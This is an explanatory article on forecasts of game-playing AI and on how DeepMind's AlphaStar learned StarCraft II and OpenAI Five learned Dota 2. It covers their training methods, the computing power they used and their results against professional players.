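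Outsiders had even less information. After the 2018 AIIDE contest, Churchill told MIT Technology Review, in *An old fashioned AI has won a StarCraft shootout*, that bots could beat some amateurs, but said of matching the top professionals, "We aren't even close." The winner, SAIDA, used strategies that a team at Samsung had written by hand. Bots from Facebook and a Chinese group, which used more modern machine learning, came second and third. Churchill's description was fair for the bots in his contest, but DeepMind had not entered.

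OpenAI expressed its expectations for Dota 2 as goals. In August 2017, at The International, the game's annual world championship, it demonstrated a bot that had beaten top players one against one, a format without the teamwork on which normal matches depend. When OpenAI introduced OpenAI Five in June 2018, it aimed to beat a team of top professionals at that August's championship, using a limited set of heroes, and warned that it might fail. OpenAI gave no probability, and a developer can announce a goal it considers unlikely, so the statement can't be scored as Brundage's forecasts can. It does show that OpenAI considered a win that summer possible.

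### Forecasts on Metaculus

Metaculus users can give a range of dates for an event, and the site combines their answers into a community forecast. Metaculus' *When will an AI system score an impressive defeat of a professional* was about StarCraft II. The user SynthBioWpnsKill1GHum2050 (2019) posted *When will an AI defeat one of the top-10 StarCraft 2 players?*, which opened on 17 November 2019. A minor question, Metaculus' *Will the SAIDA Starcraft bot win the Student Starcraft AI Tournament?* (2019), was about the bot that had won AIIDE.

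| Event | Forecasters | Community forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| An AI scores "an impressive defeat" of a StarCraft II professional | 258 | 25% by 29 January 2019, 50% by 8 August 2019, 75% by 29 July 2020 | 24 January 2019 |
| SAIDA wins the student tournament | 33 | 50% | No |
| An AI defeats one of the top ten StarCraft II players | 154 | later than 30 November 2023 | Not by 30 November 2023 |

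On the first question, the event came about six months before the community's median date and five days before its 25% date. Forecasters therefore gave a win that early slightly less than a one in four chance, so it was a mild surprise. People could revise their forecasts while the question was open, so this distribution may include forecasts made shortly before DeepMind's broadcast, and earlier versions may have looked different. The event is dated to when DeepMind revealed AlphaStar's wins, about six weeks after the first of them.

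The Metaculus median of August 2019 was roughly two years earlier than the 2016 survey's even-chance date. Metaculus users may not have been more optimistic about AI, though. An impressive win over one professional is easier than an even record against the best players, and many of the users may have known about DeepMind's project, which was not yet public when the survey took place. Whoever resolved the question also had to judge what counted as "impressive".

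The top-ten question set a clearer and much higher standard. It opened less than three weeks after DeepMind published AlphaStar's Grandmaster result. By then, as Scientific American reported, AlphaStar had been unable to beat the world's best player, but DeepMind considered its benchmark met and the StarCraft II challenge complete. Forecasters therefore had to estimate both how hard the task was and how likely anyone was to try again. A late date could mean that they thought the top players were too strong or that they expected the strongest laboratory to move on to something else, and the community forecast does not separate these two reasons.

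### Expectations after AlphaStar's first wins

In January and February 2019, soon after DeepMind revealed the matches, Korzekwa used an informal questionnaire to ask his Facebook friends, his colleagues at AI Impacts and members of an effective altruism Facebook group how surprised they were. He received 22 replies and discarded two from people who failed an attention check. The remaining 20, five of whom were affiliated with AI Impacts, rated their own expertise at an average of 4.6 out of 10 for StarCraft II and 4.9 for AI.

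Eight respondents had expected a program of AlphaStar's level around when it appeared, seven had expected it later, one had expected it earlier, and four had had no expectation. Korzekwa calculated that, when weighted by expertise, respondents had on average expected it about nine months later than it came, though the median respondent had expected it around when it came. He suggested that some of them might have brought their predictions forward in 2016, when they learned that DeepMind was working on the game.

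These answers are weaker evidence than a forecast made in advance, because the respondents already knew the result and could easily misremember having expected it. They were also a small group with an unusual interest in AI progress. Still, their muted surprise fits the Metaculus distribution, in which a win in January 2019 was early but well within the range that people considered plausible.

Korzekwa also asked for forecasts of how many years it would take until the public saw a program that played only from the pixels on the screen, acted and reacted no faster than a human, and was still clearly better than the best players. He meant to describe a program that would persuade almost anyone that AI had surpassed humans at StarCraft II for reasons other than speed. The median answer was two years, or early 2021. The average, weighted by expertise, was a little under four years, because two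 people expected it to take much longer. Korzekwa warned that he had not worded the forecasting questions carefully enough to infer very much from them.

The median date was close to the survey's even-chance date of mid-2021, and Korzekwa saw no general disagreement between the two. But the 2016 question allowed unlimited speed and required only an even record, while Korzekwa's required human speed and clear superiority. So his respondents expected a harder achievement by about the same date, perhaps because AlphaStar's wins had made them more optimistic.

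Such predictions continued after AlphaStar reached Grandmaster. At a conference in Shanghai in July 2020, Zhou Hang, a former StarCraft II champion who was then a researcher at the Chinese AI company SenseTime, predicted that AI would beat the best players in about three years. *The Next Frontier for Mind-Blowing AI*, a Sixth Tone article, reports that he told the audience current programs imitated humans and did not yet think or adapt. His three years ended in July 2023, and the Metaculus question about the top ten closed four months later without a win.

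## How did AlphaStar learn StarCraft II, and whom did it beat?

AlphaStar first learned to imitate human players from nearly a million recorded games, then improved by playing for weeks against a large and growing collection of versions of itself. In December 2018 it won all ten of its games against two professionals, Dario "TLO" Wünsch and Grzegorz "MaNa" Komincz, but every game used the same pairing of races and the same map. In the summer of 2019 a later generation played all three races anonymously on the European ladder. Its final version won 61 of 90 games and reached Grandmaster level, though the strongest professionals were probably still better.

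Vinyals and colleagues fully describe how they trained the 2019 ladder agents in the AlphaStar paper. The December 2018 agents learned through an earlier version of the same method.

### The network

At each step, AlphaStar's neural network received an overview map and a list of the visible units with their attributes. It then chose, one at a time, the command, the units, the target and how long to wait before its next look at the game. Each choice depended on the earlier ones, so the network never had to compare all 10^26 possible actions at once. It waited about 370 milliseconds between looks on average. A memory component kept track of earlier events in the game.

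The network had 139 million weights, of which it needed 55 million to play a match. DeepMind tested the design by training several versions on human games and playing them against StarCraft II's built-in "elite" opponent. The simplest version won none of its games, and the full design won 87%.

### Imitating human replays

StarCraft II can save a replay of any match, which stores the game's data rather than video. DeepMind trained AlphaStar on 971,000 anonymous replays from players rated above 3,500. For each moment in a replay, the network assigned a probability to every possible action, and training adjusted the weights to make the player's choice more probable. DeepMind trained a separate network for each race.

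Good players often do different things in the same position because they are following different plans. A network that learned only the average of their choices might mix incompatible plans. DeepMind therefore summarised each player's strategy in a statistic, z, which lists the first 20 units and buildings the player made, in order, and which units, buildings and upgrades appeared over the whole game. The network received z as an extra input, so it learned what a player with that plan would do next. DeepMind left z blank in 10% of cases, so the network also learned to play without being given a plan.

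DeepMind then trained the network further on 16,000 games won by players rated above 6,200. This raised its win rate against the elite bot from 87% to 96% in Protoss-versus-Protoss games. On the ladder, the resulting agents were rated 3,947 with Terran, 3,607 with Protoss and 3,544 with Zerg, which on average put them above 84% of human players.

These ratings are low given the players the network copied. Every player in the data was rated above 3,500, and those in the last round of training were above 6,200, but the network played about as well as the weakest players in the data. One likely reason is that an imitator's small errors lead it into positions that the players it copied rarely faced, where it has few examples to follow.

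### Learning from wins and losses

The next stage was reinforcement learning, with the result of the game as the main reward. A win after an hour counted as much as one after five minutes. Alongside the policy, DeepMind trained a value function, V, which predicts the final result from the current state of the game. After an agent played, training changed the policy's weights in the direction

ρ (G − V(s)) ∇ log π(a | s),

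where s is everything the agent had observed, a is the action it took, π(a | s) is the probability its policy gave to that action, and G is a measure of how the game went afterwards. If the game went better than V predicted, the action becomes more probable, and if it went worse, less probable. The factor ρ corrects for age. The games came from slightly older copies of the agent, so ρ reduces the weight of actions that the current policy would rarely choose.

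To help work out which actions deserved credit for a win, DeepMind gave the value function information about the opponent's units during training, which made its predictions more accurate. The extra information gave AlphaStar no unfair advantage in real matches, because it used only the policy to play. In a test against a fixed set of opponents, agents trained this way won 82% of their games, compared with 22% for agents whose value function had information only about their own side.

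The other change was to the definition of G. If an agent makes a good attack and then wastes it with a blunder, the result of the game would count against the attack as well. DeepMind's rule, the upgoing policy update, follows the real game only as long as each next action turns out at least as well as expected. From the first action that turns out worse, it uses the value function's prediction instead. The attack then gets credit for the position it created, despite the later blunder. Adding this rule raised the win rate in the same test from 73% to 82%.

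### How human data kept strategies varied

Reinforcement learning only improves on actions that the agent tries, and many good StarCraft strategies look bad at first. Vinyals and colleagues give the example of an agent that has learned to fight with ground units. If it builds a few flying units and handles them badly, it loses more often, so training pushes it back to ground units. To discover that flying units are useful, it would have to build and control them well over thousands of steps, which is extremely unlikely to happen by chance.

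DeepMind used the human games in three ways to prevent this. Each agent began reinforcement learning as a copy of the imitation network. Training then penalized the agent throughout whenever its action probabilities moved away from that network's. The main agents also often received a plan z from a randomly chosen human game and earned extra reward for following it. One such reward depended on the edit distance between the agent's build order and the human's, which is the number of changes needed to turn one into the other. Each type of extra reward applied only a quarter of the time, so the agents also practised playing purely to win. On the ladder they received no plan and chose their own openings.

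To measure how much each part of the method contributed, DeepMind ran ablations, which are experiments that remove or change one component at a time. These used a smaller set-up, with Protoss against Protoss on a single map and less than a tenth of the full training. The results are in Elo points, on a scale where a bot that does nothing has 0 and the chance that one agent beats another is

1 / (1 + e^(−(r₁ − r₂)/400)).

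| Use of human data | Elo |
|---|---|
| None | 149 |
| Imitation only, with no reinforcement learning | 936 |
| Reinforcement learning that starts from the imitation network | 1,020 |
| The same, with a penalty for moving away from it | 1,400 |
| The same, with rewards for following human plans | 1,540 |

An agent that learned without human data was weaker than the game's "very easy" bot, which has 418 points on this scale, compared with 603 for the elite bot. Only starting reinforcement learning from the imitation network added just 84 points to what imitation had achieved. Most of the gain came from keeping the agent close to human play during training.

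DeepMind was confident that without prior knowledge there was "almost no chance" of developing successful strategies, even with a diverse league of opponents. The ablations do not prove that a program could never learn StarCraft II from nothing, because a longer run or a different way of exploring might have worked. Unlike AlphaStar, DeepMind's chess and Go program AlphaZero learned entirely from games against itself.

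### Why plain self-play goes in circles

An agent that plays only against its latest self can go in circles in StarCraft II. Among Protoss units, for example, Immortals beat Stalkers, Void Rays beat Immortals because they fly and Immortals can't shoot upwards, and Stalkers, which can shoot upwards, beat Void Rays. An agent that relies on Stalkers will learn to build Immortals to beat itself, then Void Rays, then Stalkers again. Each time it switches, it also loses practice with the units it dropped, which DeepMind calls forgetting.

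The usual remedy is to keep old versions as opponents. When the agent meets all of them with equal probability, the method is called fictitious self-play. In two-player games where one side's gain is the other's loss, this mixture converges in theory to a Nash equilibrium, which in such games is a mix of strategies that no opponent can exploit. But DeepMind found that fictitious self-play was not enough to produce strong agents in StarCraft II. Most old versions soon lose nearly every game, so the agent learns little from playing them.

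### Choosing opponents by difficulty

DeepMind's answer was prioritized fictitious self-play, which chooses opponents according to how hard they are to beat. If A is the learning agent and C stands for each of the past players in turn, the probability that A's next opponent is B is

f(P[A beats B]) / Σ_C f(P[A beats C]),

where f is a weighting function. DeepMind's default was f(x) = (1 − x)^p, which gives more weight to opponents that A seldom beats. A larger p concentrates more of the games on the hardest ones. The alternative, f(x) = x(1 − x), gives the most weight to opponents that A beats half the time. DeepMind used it for agents that were struggling, because an agent learns little from an opponent that always crushes it.

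Suppose A has four past players to choose from and beats them in 100%, 90%, 50% and 20% of games. The table shows how often A would meet each one under each rule.

| A's win rate against the opponent | Equal probability | (1 − x), p = 1 | (1 − x)², p = 2 | x(1 − x) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 25% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 90% | 25% | 7% | 1% | 18% |
| 50% | 25% | 36% | 28% | 50% |
| 20% | 25% | 57% | 71% | 32% |

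The difference is larger when there are many past players and only one is dangerous. Suppose A beats 99 of them 95% of the time but wins only 10% of its games against the last. With equal probabilities, A would meet that player in 1% of its games and could ignore it with almost no effect on its average win rate. With p = 2, A would meet it in about 77% of its games and would have to learn to beat it. The rule therefore pushes an agent to improve its worst result instead of its average. This matters for a program that will play humans, because they look for its worst matchup.

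DeepMind compared four ways of choosing opponents in the smaller set-up. Besides Elo, it recorded each agent's lowest win rate against any of its own past versions, averaged over training.

| Opponents | Elo | Lowest win rate against a past version |
|---|---|---|
| All past versions with equal probability | 1,143 | 69% |
| Past versions by difficulty | 1,273 | 70% |
| Only the current version (plain self-play) | 1,519 | 46% |
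| Half current version, half past versions by difficulty | 1,540 | 71% |

Plain self-play produced an agent rated only 21 Elo points below the mixture, which gave the mixture about a 51% chance of winning. But the self-play agent usually had at least one older version that it lost to more often than not. The ratings alone did not show this weakness, but a human opponent with time to look for it might have found it.

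### The league

DeepMind trained a league of 12 agents at once, with different jobs, to bring in strategies that a single agent would not find. It compares this to a StarCraft player who asks friends to practise particular strategies against them, with the friends trying to expose the player's flaws rather than become the best player. According to Kahn, project co-lead David Silver likewise compared the exploiters, the agents that look for flaws, to a boxer's sparring partners.

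The main agents, one for each race, would eventually play humans. Main exploiters looked for weaknesses in the current main agents, while league exploiters looked for strategies that no player in the league could beat. From time to time, the league saved a frozen copy of each agent as a new player for others to train against.

| Type | Agents | Opponents | When the league saves a copy | Restart from the imitation network |
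|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main agent | 3 | 35% current main agents, 50% all past players by difficulty, 15% past main exploiters and old main agents it can no longer beat | Every 2 billion steps | Never |
| Main exploiter | 3 | Main agents | After beating all three main agents in over 70% of games, or after 4 billion steps | After every copy |
| League exploiter | 6 | All past players, by difficulty | After beating all players in over 70% of games, or after 2 billion steps | 25% chance after each copy |

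Without restarts, an exploiter would eventually become a good all-round player, like the three main agents already in the league. Starting again from human play gives it a chance to find a different weakness. Its strategy can be fragile, since it only has to work against the current league, and it is no longer needed once the main agents have learned to beat it. A new main exploiter usually can't beat a main agent that has trained for weeks, so while its chance of winning is below 20%, it also plays against older versions of the main agents.

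In the ablations, a league with only main agents reached 1,540 Elo. Adding main exploiters raised this to 1,693, and also adding league exploiters raised it to 1,824. An agent with 1,824 points would beat one with 1,540 about 67% of the time. DeepMind also measured how well each league could exploit other leagues without being exploitable itself. This score rose more steeply, from 6% to 35% to 62%.

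The full league created almost 900 players in 44 days. Among the Protoss players, DeepMind counted about 3 million rock-paper-scissors cycles that involved at least one exploiter, where each player beat the next in at least 70% of games. Only about 200 cycles involved main agents alone, and newer main agents consistently beat older ones. Over the same period, the main exploiters did worse and worse against the main agents, and the main agents did better against 17 test strategies not used in their training, such as early flying units. Those strategies came from DeepMind's own agents, which played in ways its researchers had chosen, so they are a weaker test than an inventive human.

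### Computing power

DeepMind trained the 12 agents for 44 days. For each agent, it ran 16,000 matches at the same time and used 32 of Google's tensor processing units (TPUs), chips designed for neural networks. In total, training used 384 TPUs for about 405,000 chip-hours, plus the equivalent of about 50,000 ordinary processor cores to run the game. A trained agent could play on a single consumer graphics card.

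Kahn reported that the system played the equivalent of 200 years of StarCraft in those 44 days. DeepMind gave the same figure in January 2019 for its most heavily trained agents, which had trained for only 14 days with 16 TPUs each. The training speed in the AlphaStar paper implies far more for the ladder agents, probably over a thousand years each. A professional who practised ten hours a day for 20 years would have played for a total of about eight years, so AlphaStar needed much more practice than a human to reach a similar level.

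Few other groups had the computing power to do this. *TStarBot-X* (2020), an independent attempt to train a StarCraft II league, confirmed that choosing opponents by difficulty let its agent keep surpassing its older versions. But giving exploiters as many training steps as DeepMind did would have taken more than 10 days per round. With fewer steps, the exploiters were too weak to challenge the main agent, and they fell further behind as training continued. The league therefore seems to need a lot of computing power to work as intended. *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (2024) lists three later studies that improved on the procedure.

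### The December 2018 matches

The December 2018 agents came from an earlier league that ran for 14 days. Its agents had their own goals, such as beating one particular competitor or building more of a certain unit. Early on, many favoured quick, risky attacks, but these became less common as other agents learned to stop them. Later agents built more workers than most human players consider useful, which made their economies stronger.

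DeepMind trained these agents only for Protoss against Protoss, on the map Catalyst LE and in version 4.6.2 of the game. Restricting them to one race saved training time, but the matches tested only one of StarCraft II's six race pairings, on one map. The agents also had looser limits on how fast they could act than later agents did, and they could see all visible parts of the map without moving a camera.

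AlphaStar beat TLO 5–0. TLO was a professional Zerg player, but he had to play Protoss because it was the only race AlphaStar could play. He was still good enough at Protoss for the Grandmaster league, but DeepMind's chart put his Protoss rating at about 5,500, roughly 800 points below his usual rating. Under the rating model, a player 800 points ahead wins about 92% of games, so AlphaStar beat a professional who was playing below professional strength.

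After another week of training, AlphaStar also beat MaNa 5–0. He was a much stronger test because Protoss was his usual race. DeepMind described him as one of the ten strongest Protoss players and rated him at nearly 7,000 in its chart. The ranking site Aligulac placed him slightly lower, at 12th among Protoss players and 38th overall, according to Vice's *DeepMind's 'StarCraft' Victory Was as Worrying as It Was Impressive*.

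If AlphaStar had only a 55% chance of winning each game against MaNa, it would still have swept the series about 5% of the time. Its five wins therefore show with reasonable confidence that it was the better side under those conditions, but not by how much. Irpan (2019) points out in *An Overdue Post on AlphaStar, Part 2* that DeepMind chose the five agents that formed the least exploitable mixture and used a different one in each game. Anything MaNa learned about one agent's habits might not apply to the next. Human professionals also change strategies during a series, but their opponents can study their past games beforehand.

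Neither player had faced anything like AlphaStar before. *Have Hope, Humanity* (Newcomb, 2019) reports that TLO defended MaNa on Twitter after DeepMind published the results, writing that it was very difficult to play an opponent so unlike a human without previous experience. MaNa said he had realised how much his play depended on forcing mistakes and exploiting human reactions. Both comments suggest that some of AlphaStar's advantage came from being unfamiliar, an advantage that shrinks with practice. MaNa won his next game, against a newer agent that had to use a camera.

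### Anonymous games on the European ladder

DeepMind and Blizzard next tested AlphaStar on the ladder. It had to move a camera and act within stricter speed limits, and it played as and against all three races. DeepMind trained the new league from scratch, starting with imitation networks rather than agents from earlier experiments. Each race had a single network, so the agents no longer changed from game to game.

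Blizzard's *DeepMind Research on Ladder* announced the experiment in July 2019. Players could choose whether to play against AlphaStar, and most agreed, but they did not know which of their opponents it was. Matchmaking and ratings worked as usual. AlphaStar did not learn from these games.

AlphaStar played 360 games on the European server, on game version 4.9.3. DeepMind tested each race at three stages of training, with 30 games after imitation alone, 60 after 27 days in the league and 30 after the full 44 days. The games were on Cyber Forest, Kairos Junction, King's Cove and New Repugnancy. Blizzard had changed the ladder's seven maps a few weeks before the test, and these were the only four of them AlphaStar had trained on. Human players may exclude up to three maps, so playing on four was within the normal rules, but the results do not show how well AlphaStar would have played on an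 unfamiliar map.

AlphaStar's anonymity partly failed during the second stage. According to Scientific American's *AI Beats Top Human Players at Strategy Game StarCraft II*, some players noticed after 50 games that three accounts had played exactly the same number of games over a similar period. The replays also showed actions that would be extremely difficult for a human. DeepMind stopped that stage while the agents' ratings were still rising, so their placing in the top 0.5% of players may understate their strength. For the final stage, it spread the games over several accounts.

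Each of these accounts played too few games for DeepMind to rely on the rating the ladder displayed. DeepMind instead used Blizzard's formula for the chance of winning to find the rating that made the actual wins and losses most probable. To check the method, it estimated TLO's rating from his 200 most recent matches and got 6,334, compared with his ladder average of 6,336.

The table shows the results of the final agents. The percentiles refer to ranked players on the European server.

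| AlphaStar's race | Rating (MMR) | Percentile | All games | Against Protoss | Against Terran | Against Zerg |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protoss | 6,275 | 99.93 | 25 of 30 | 11 of 14 | 4 of 4 | 10 of 12 |
| Terran | 6,048 | 99.86 | 18 of 30 | 4 of 8 | 4 of 7 | 10 of 15 |
| Zerg | 5,835 | 99.76 | 18 of 30 | 8 of 14 | 5 of 10 | 5 of 6 |

### What ninety games can and cannot show

The ladder results are good evidence that AlphaStar was far better than an ordinary strong player. It could not choose its opponents, they did not know they were playing AlphaStar, and it won 68% of its games, mostly against players near the top of the ladder.

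The exact ratings are less certain, because the rating model gives a standard error of roughly 130 to 155 points for 30 games. The 227-point gap between the Protoss and Terran agents could easily be due to luck, while the 440-point gap between Protoss and Zerg probably reflects a real difference. Vinyals and colleagues reported Grandmaster level for all three races, but the Zerg agent was close to the cutoff. Its percentile of 99.76 among 90,000 players corresponds to about 216th place, and Grandmaster has 200 places. The other two agents would have been around 63rd and 126th. The results for individual race pairings, some based on four to eight games, are very weak evidence.

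The sample contains even less information about the very best players. Win rates of 60% and 83% imply that AlphaStar's typical opponents had ratings of about 5,700 to 5,900. Some were professionals, but few can have been near MaNa's rating of almost 7,000. The rating model predicts that the Protoss agent would win about 10% of its games against a player rated 7,000, the Terran agent 5% and the Zerg agent 2%. These extrapolations assume that a single number captures how well a player does against everyone. This is a weak assumption in StarCraft II, where many strategies form cycles in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A.

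At a press briefing, Vinyals estimated that probably between 50 and 100 players in the world could still beat AlphaStar, Kahn reported. He must have meant players who would win more often than not, since AlphaStar had just lost 29 of its 90 games to a broader group. His range fits the Protoss agent best. About 60 accounts on the European server alone had higher ratings than that agent. Some professionals own several accounts, but the European ratings also leave out many of the strongest players, who compete in South Korea. The number was probably higher for the Terran and Zerg agents. The 2024 survey's claim that AlphaStar "dominates" one-on-one StarCraft II is therefore too strong.

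Other researchers disagreed about how strong AlphaStar was. Jon Dodge, an AI researcher at Oregon State University, told Scientific American that he had not expected AI to become essentially superhuman at the game so quickly, "maybe not for another couple of years". Dave Churchill, who had run the bot contests, called AlphaStar the strongest StarCraft program so far but not close to the level of a world champion. He thought it was still vulnerable to strategies it had not seen before.

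The ladder test could not settle Churchill's objection. Vinyals and colleagues acknowledged that they had designed it to estimate strength under steady conditions, and that it did not directly measure how easily people could exploit AlphaStar by playing it repeatedly.

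## How did OpenAI Five learn Dota 2, and how much of the game did it play?

OpenAI Five learned Dota 2 by playing about 45,000 years of games against itself between June 2018 and April 2019, without first imitating human players as AlphaStar had. It lost both of its games at The International in August 2018. Over the next eight months it won all 12 of its recorded games against professional teams, ending with a 2–0 win over OG, the reigning world champions. In that match the teams could choose from only 17 of the game's 117 heroes, and nobody could use items that give a player extra units to control. Hand-written scripts controlled some of the program's choices, such as which items to buy.

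### Five copies of one network

Five copies of one neural network each controlled a hero. They used the same 159 million weights, so anything the network learned from playing one hero was available to the others. Because teammates share vision, the copies received almost identical input, about 16,000 numbers taken directly from the game's software. One additional input identified the hero each copy controlled.

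About 84% of the weights belonged to a long short-term memory (LSTM), a type of recurrent network that carries a summary of earlier events from one step to the next. Each copy of the network kept its own memory. The copies had no channel for sending each other messages (OpenAI, 2018), so their teamwork had to come from reacting to the same situation with the same learned habits.

### Proximal policy optimisation

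OpenAI trained the network with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a reinforcement learning method that limits how far each update can change the policy. Like AlphaStar's training, PPO favours actions that turned out better than a value function predicted. But the games used for an update were played by the policy before that update, so they are a poor guide to how a very different policy would do. *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017), which introduced the method, warns that updates would be far too large without a constraint.

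PPO therefore maximises a clipped objective, which *Clipping-Free Policy Optimization for Large Language Models* (2026) also sets out:

E[ min( r A, clip(r, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) A ) ].

Here r is the probability of an action under the new policy divided by its probability under the old one. A is the advantage, an estimate of how much better the action turned out than expected. E is the average over the recorded actions. The clip function keeps r between 1 − ε and 1 + ε, and OpenAI set ε to 0.2.

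Suppose the old policy chose a certain attack 10% of the time, and the attack went better than expected. Raising its probability improves the objective only up to 12%. If the attack went worse than expected, lowering its probability improves the objective only down to 8%. Taking the minimum of the clipped and unclipped terms matters when an update has moved the probability in the wrong direction. If the probability of the good attack has fallen to 5%, the unclipped term, 0.5A, is smaller than the clipped one, 0.8A, so the objective uses the unclipped term and training can push the probability back up.

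The advantage also depends on how far ahead the training looks. A reward that arrives n steps later counts only γⁿ as much as an immediate one, where γ is slightly below 1. Berner and colleagues convert this into a horizon in game time,

H = T / (1 − γ),

where T is the 0.133 seconds between steps. They lengthened the horizon from one minute to 14 minutes over the course of training. In a separate test, they took an agent trained with a three-minute horizon and continued its training with different ones. Longer horizons produced stronger agents, up to the longest they tried (6 to 12 minutes), though the gains shrank.

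This surprised OpenAI, which had expected such long games to require new ideas such as hierarchical reinforcement learning. Miles Brundage had also thought hierarchical reinforcement learning might be needed for StarCraft. In April 2019, OpenAI (2019) concluded that "the fundamental improvement we needed for this problem was scale".

Each update to OpenAI Five averaged over one to three million time steps. In small experiments early in training, using eight times as much data per update made learning about 2.5 times faster. Reaching the same skill therefore took roughly three times as much computing (8 / 2.5), but less time. The data also had to be recent. At first, the machines playing the games sent their data only after a whole game, when it was hours old and often useless or harmful. OpenAI later had them send it after every 34 seconds of play.

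### Rewards and team spirit

The network earned rewards for winning and for events that good players generally consider useful. OpenAI's staff chose the rewards at the start of the project from their own knowledge of the game and changed them little afterwards. The table shows some of them.

| Event | Reward | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|
| Winning the game | 5 | each hero on the team |
| Destroying an enemy tower | 2.25 to 4.5, depending on the tower | each hero on the team |
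| Destroying enemy barracks | 6 | each hero on the team |
| Gaining 1,000 gold | 6 | the hero who gains it |
| Dying | −1 | the hero who dies |
| Killing an enemy hero | −0.6, on top of the rewards for the gold and experience it brings | the hero who makes the kill |

The reward for a kill was negative because the gold and experience from a kill already earned so much reward that OpenAI had to reduce the total.

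OpenAI then subtracted the enemy team's average reward from each hero's reward, so that the two sides could not both gain by cooperating. Heroes also grow much stronger during a match, so rewards from late events would have dominated the total. OpenAI therefore multiplied every reward except the one for winning or losing by 0.6 for each ten minutes played. After half an hour, destroying barracks was worth about 1.3 instead of 6, far less than winning.

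The last adjustment, team spirit, determined how much the heroes shared their rewards. If a hero earned ρᵢ and the team's average was ρ̄, the hero received

rᵢ = (1 − τ) ρᵢ + τ ρ̄,

where τ is the team spirit. Suppose one hero earns 10 and the other four earn nothing. With τ = 0.3, that hero receives 7.6 and each teammate 0.6. With τ = 1, all five receive 2, and no hero gains by taking resources that a teammate could use better.

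The team ultimately needs full reward sharing, but sharing makes learning harder at the start because a hero may receive a reward for something a teammate did. OpenAI therefore raised τ, the degree of sharing, from 0.3 to 1 during training. Small experiments supported this order: low values of τ led to the fastest learning at first, but medium values soon overtook them. William "Blitz" Lee, a Dota 2 commentator who played against an early version, compared the program to "five selfless players".

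### Learning without human games

OpenAI Five started with random weights and no recorded games. At first its heroes wandered around the map. After several hours of training they were collecting gold and fighting over territory, and after several days they used basic human strategies. DeepMind, by contrast, had believed an agent stood almost no chance of learning StarCraft II without human data.

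One reason for the difference is that OpenAI supplied human knowledge in other ways. The rewards encoded what good players value, and the scripts for buying items followed sensible human choices. OpenAI also randomly swapped items during training to prepare the network for opponents who bought other things. For this it used statistics on what humans usually buy, which was its only use of data from human games. In a small experiment, Berner and colleagues removed all rewards except those for winning and losing. The program learned more slowly but still came to beat a hand-written bot consistently, so the extra rewards helped a great deal but were not necessary to reach that modest level.

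OpenAI Five played a fifth of its training games against older versions of itself. OpenAI gave each older version a score q and chose it with a probability proportional to e^q. An older version's score fell whenever it lost to the current one, so the program played less and less often against opponents it had already mastered. This resembles how AlphaStar chose opponents by difficulty, but OpenAI had nothing like the exploiter agents in DeepMind's league.

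OpenAI created most of the variety in training by randomising the games. Each game used randomly selected heroes with varied starting strength and gold. OpenAI also varied the health of Roshan, a powerful monster that gives valuable bonuses to the team that kills it. Early versions of the program always lost to Roshan at full health and would have learned never to approach it. Because its health was sometimes close to zero, they could kill it and learn that doing so was worthwhile.

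### Surgery and the retraining run

Valve regularly published new versions of Dota 2 while OpenAI was training on it, and OpenAI was also adding heroes, items and inputs to its system. Changing a network's inputs or size normally requires training it again from scratch, but OpenAI developed techniques, which it called surgery, for altering a trained network without losing its skill.

The simplest case is adding an input. If a layer of the network computes y = Wx, OpenAI can lengthen x and add matching columns of zeros to the weights W. The enlarged layer gives exactly the same output as before, so the program plays as well as it did. Training then moves the new weights away from zero if the new information is useful. A similar method works for adding units inside the network.

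OpenAI had to introduce new rules and actions gradually. For example, a player whose hero has died can spend gold to revive it at once, which is called a buyback. A script made this decision until December 2018. When OpenAI first let the network control buybacks in every game, the network made worse choices than the script had, and its whole strategy began to adapt to games in which everybody misused buybacks. OpenAI solved this by giving the network control in a small share of training games and slowly raising that share to 100%.

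OpenAI changed the program more than twenty times in ten months without restarting its training. Eight days before the match against OG, OpenAI moved the program to a new version of Dota 2, which it would not have had time to do if it had needed to retrain the program from the beginning.

To find out how much surgery had held the program back, OpenAI trained a new network, called Rerun, from May to July 2019 with the final rules and design from the start. Rerun took two months and about a fifth of the original run's computing power, and it won more than 98% of its games against the final OpenAI Five. The original network had apparently stopped improving at a lower level than a new one could reach. But OpenAI could not have run Rerun in 2018, because it learned much of the final design along the way. Berner and colleagues estimate that restarting training after every surgery would have stretched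 the project to 40 months. During Rerun, the program's skill also began to decline because of Divine Rapier, an item that enemies can pick up when its owner dies. This had not happened in the original run, and skill kept rising only when OpenAI banned the program from buying the item.

Berner and colleagues report no games between Rerun and human teams. Rerun outperformed the system that beat OG, so it would very likely have done at least as well against humans, but the two versions may share weaknesses that only humans would exploit.

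### Computing power and years of play

The table gives OpenAI's estimates of the computing used to train its Dota 2 systems, in petaflop/s-days. One petaflop/s-day is the work of a machine that performs 10^15 operations per second for a day.

| System | Petaflop/s-days |
|---|---|
| One-against-one bot (2017) | 8 |
| OpenAI Five, 6 June 2018 | 11 |
| OpenAI Five, 5 August 2018 | 35 |
| OpenAI Five, 13 April 2019 (the OG match) | about 770 |
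| Rerun, July 2019 | about 150 |

These figures count only the processors that updated the network, which accounted for about 30% of the training cost. Most of the rest came from running the games and computing the network's decisions in them.

In June 2018, OpenAI Five played 180 years of Dota 2 a day, using 256 GPUs and 128,000 CPU cores. The Register's *What does it take for an OpenAI bot to best Dota 2* (2018) puts this at 900 years a day if each of the five heroes is counted separately. By April 2019, the program had averaged 250 years a day over about 180 days of actual training, for a total of 45,000 years.

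### The matches

In the spring of 2018, OpenAI Five went from beating a scripted bot to beating amateurs. By June it had defeated teams of OpenAI and Valve employees. It also won two of its first three games against each of two teams whose members trained together, one amateur and one semi-professional. Berner and colleagues list the later games against strong players.

| Date | Opponent | Games won and lost by OpenAI Five | How the heroes were selected |
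|---|---|---|---|
| 5 August 2018 | Commentators and former professionals | 2–1 | Draft, then the audience chose the program's heroes in game three |
| 9 August 2018, private | Team Secret | 1–2 | Draft |
| 22 August 2018 | paiN Gaming | 0–1 | Fixed line-ups |
| 23 August 2018 | Chinese star players | 0–1 | Fixed line-ups |
| 5 October 2018, private | Team Lithium | 3–0 | Fixed line-ups twice, draft once |
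| 16 January 2019, private | SG Esports | 4–0 | Fixed line-ups, draft, and the same heroes for both sides twice |
| 1 February 2019, private | Alliance | 3–0 | Draft, with the roles reversed in one game |
| 13 April 2019 | OG | 2–0 | Draft |

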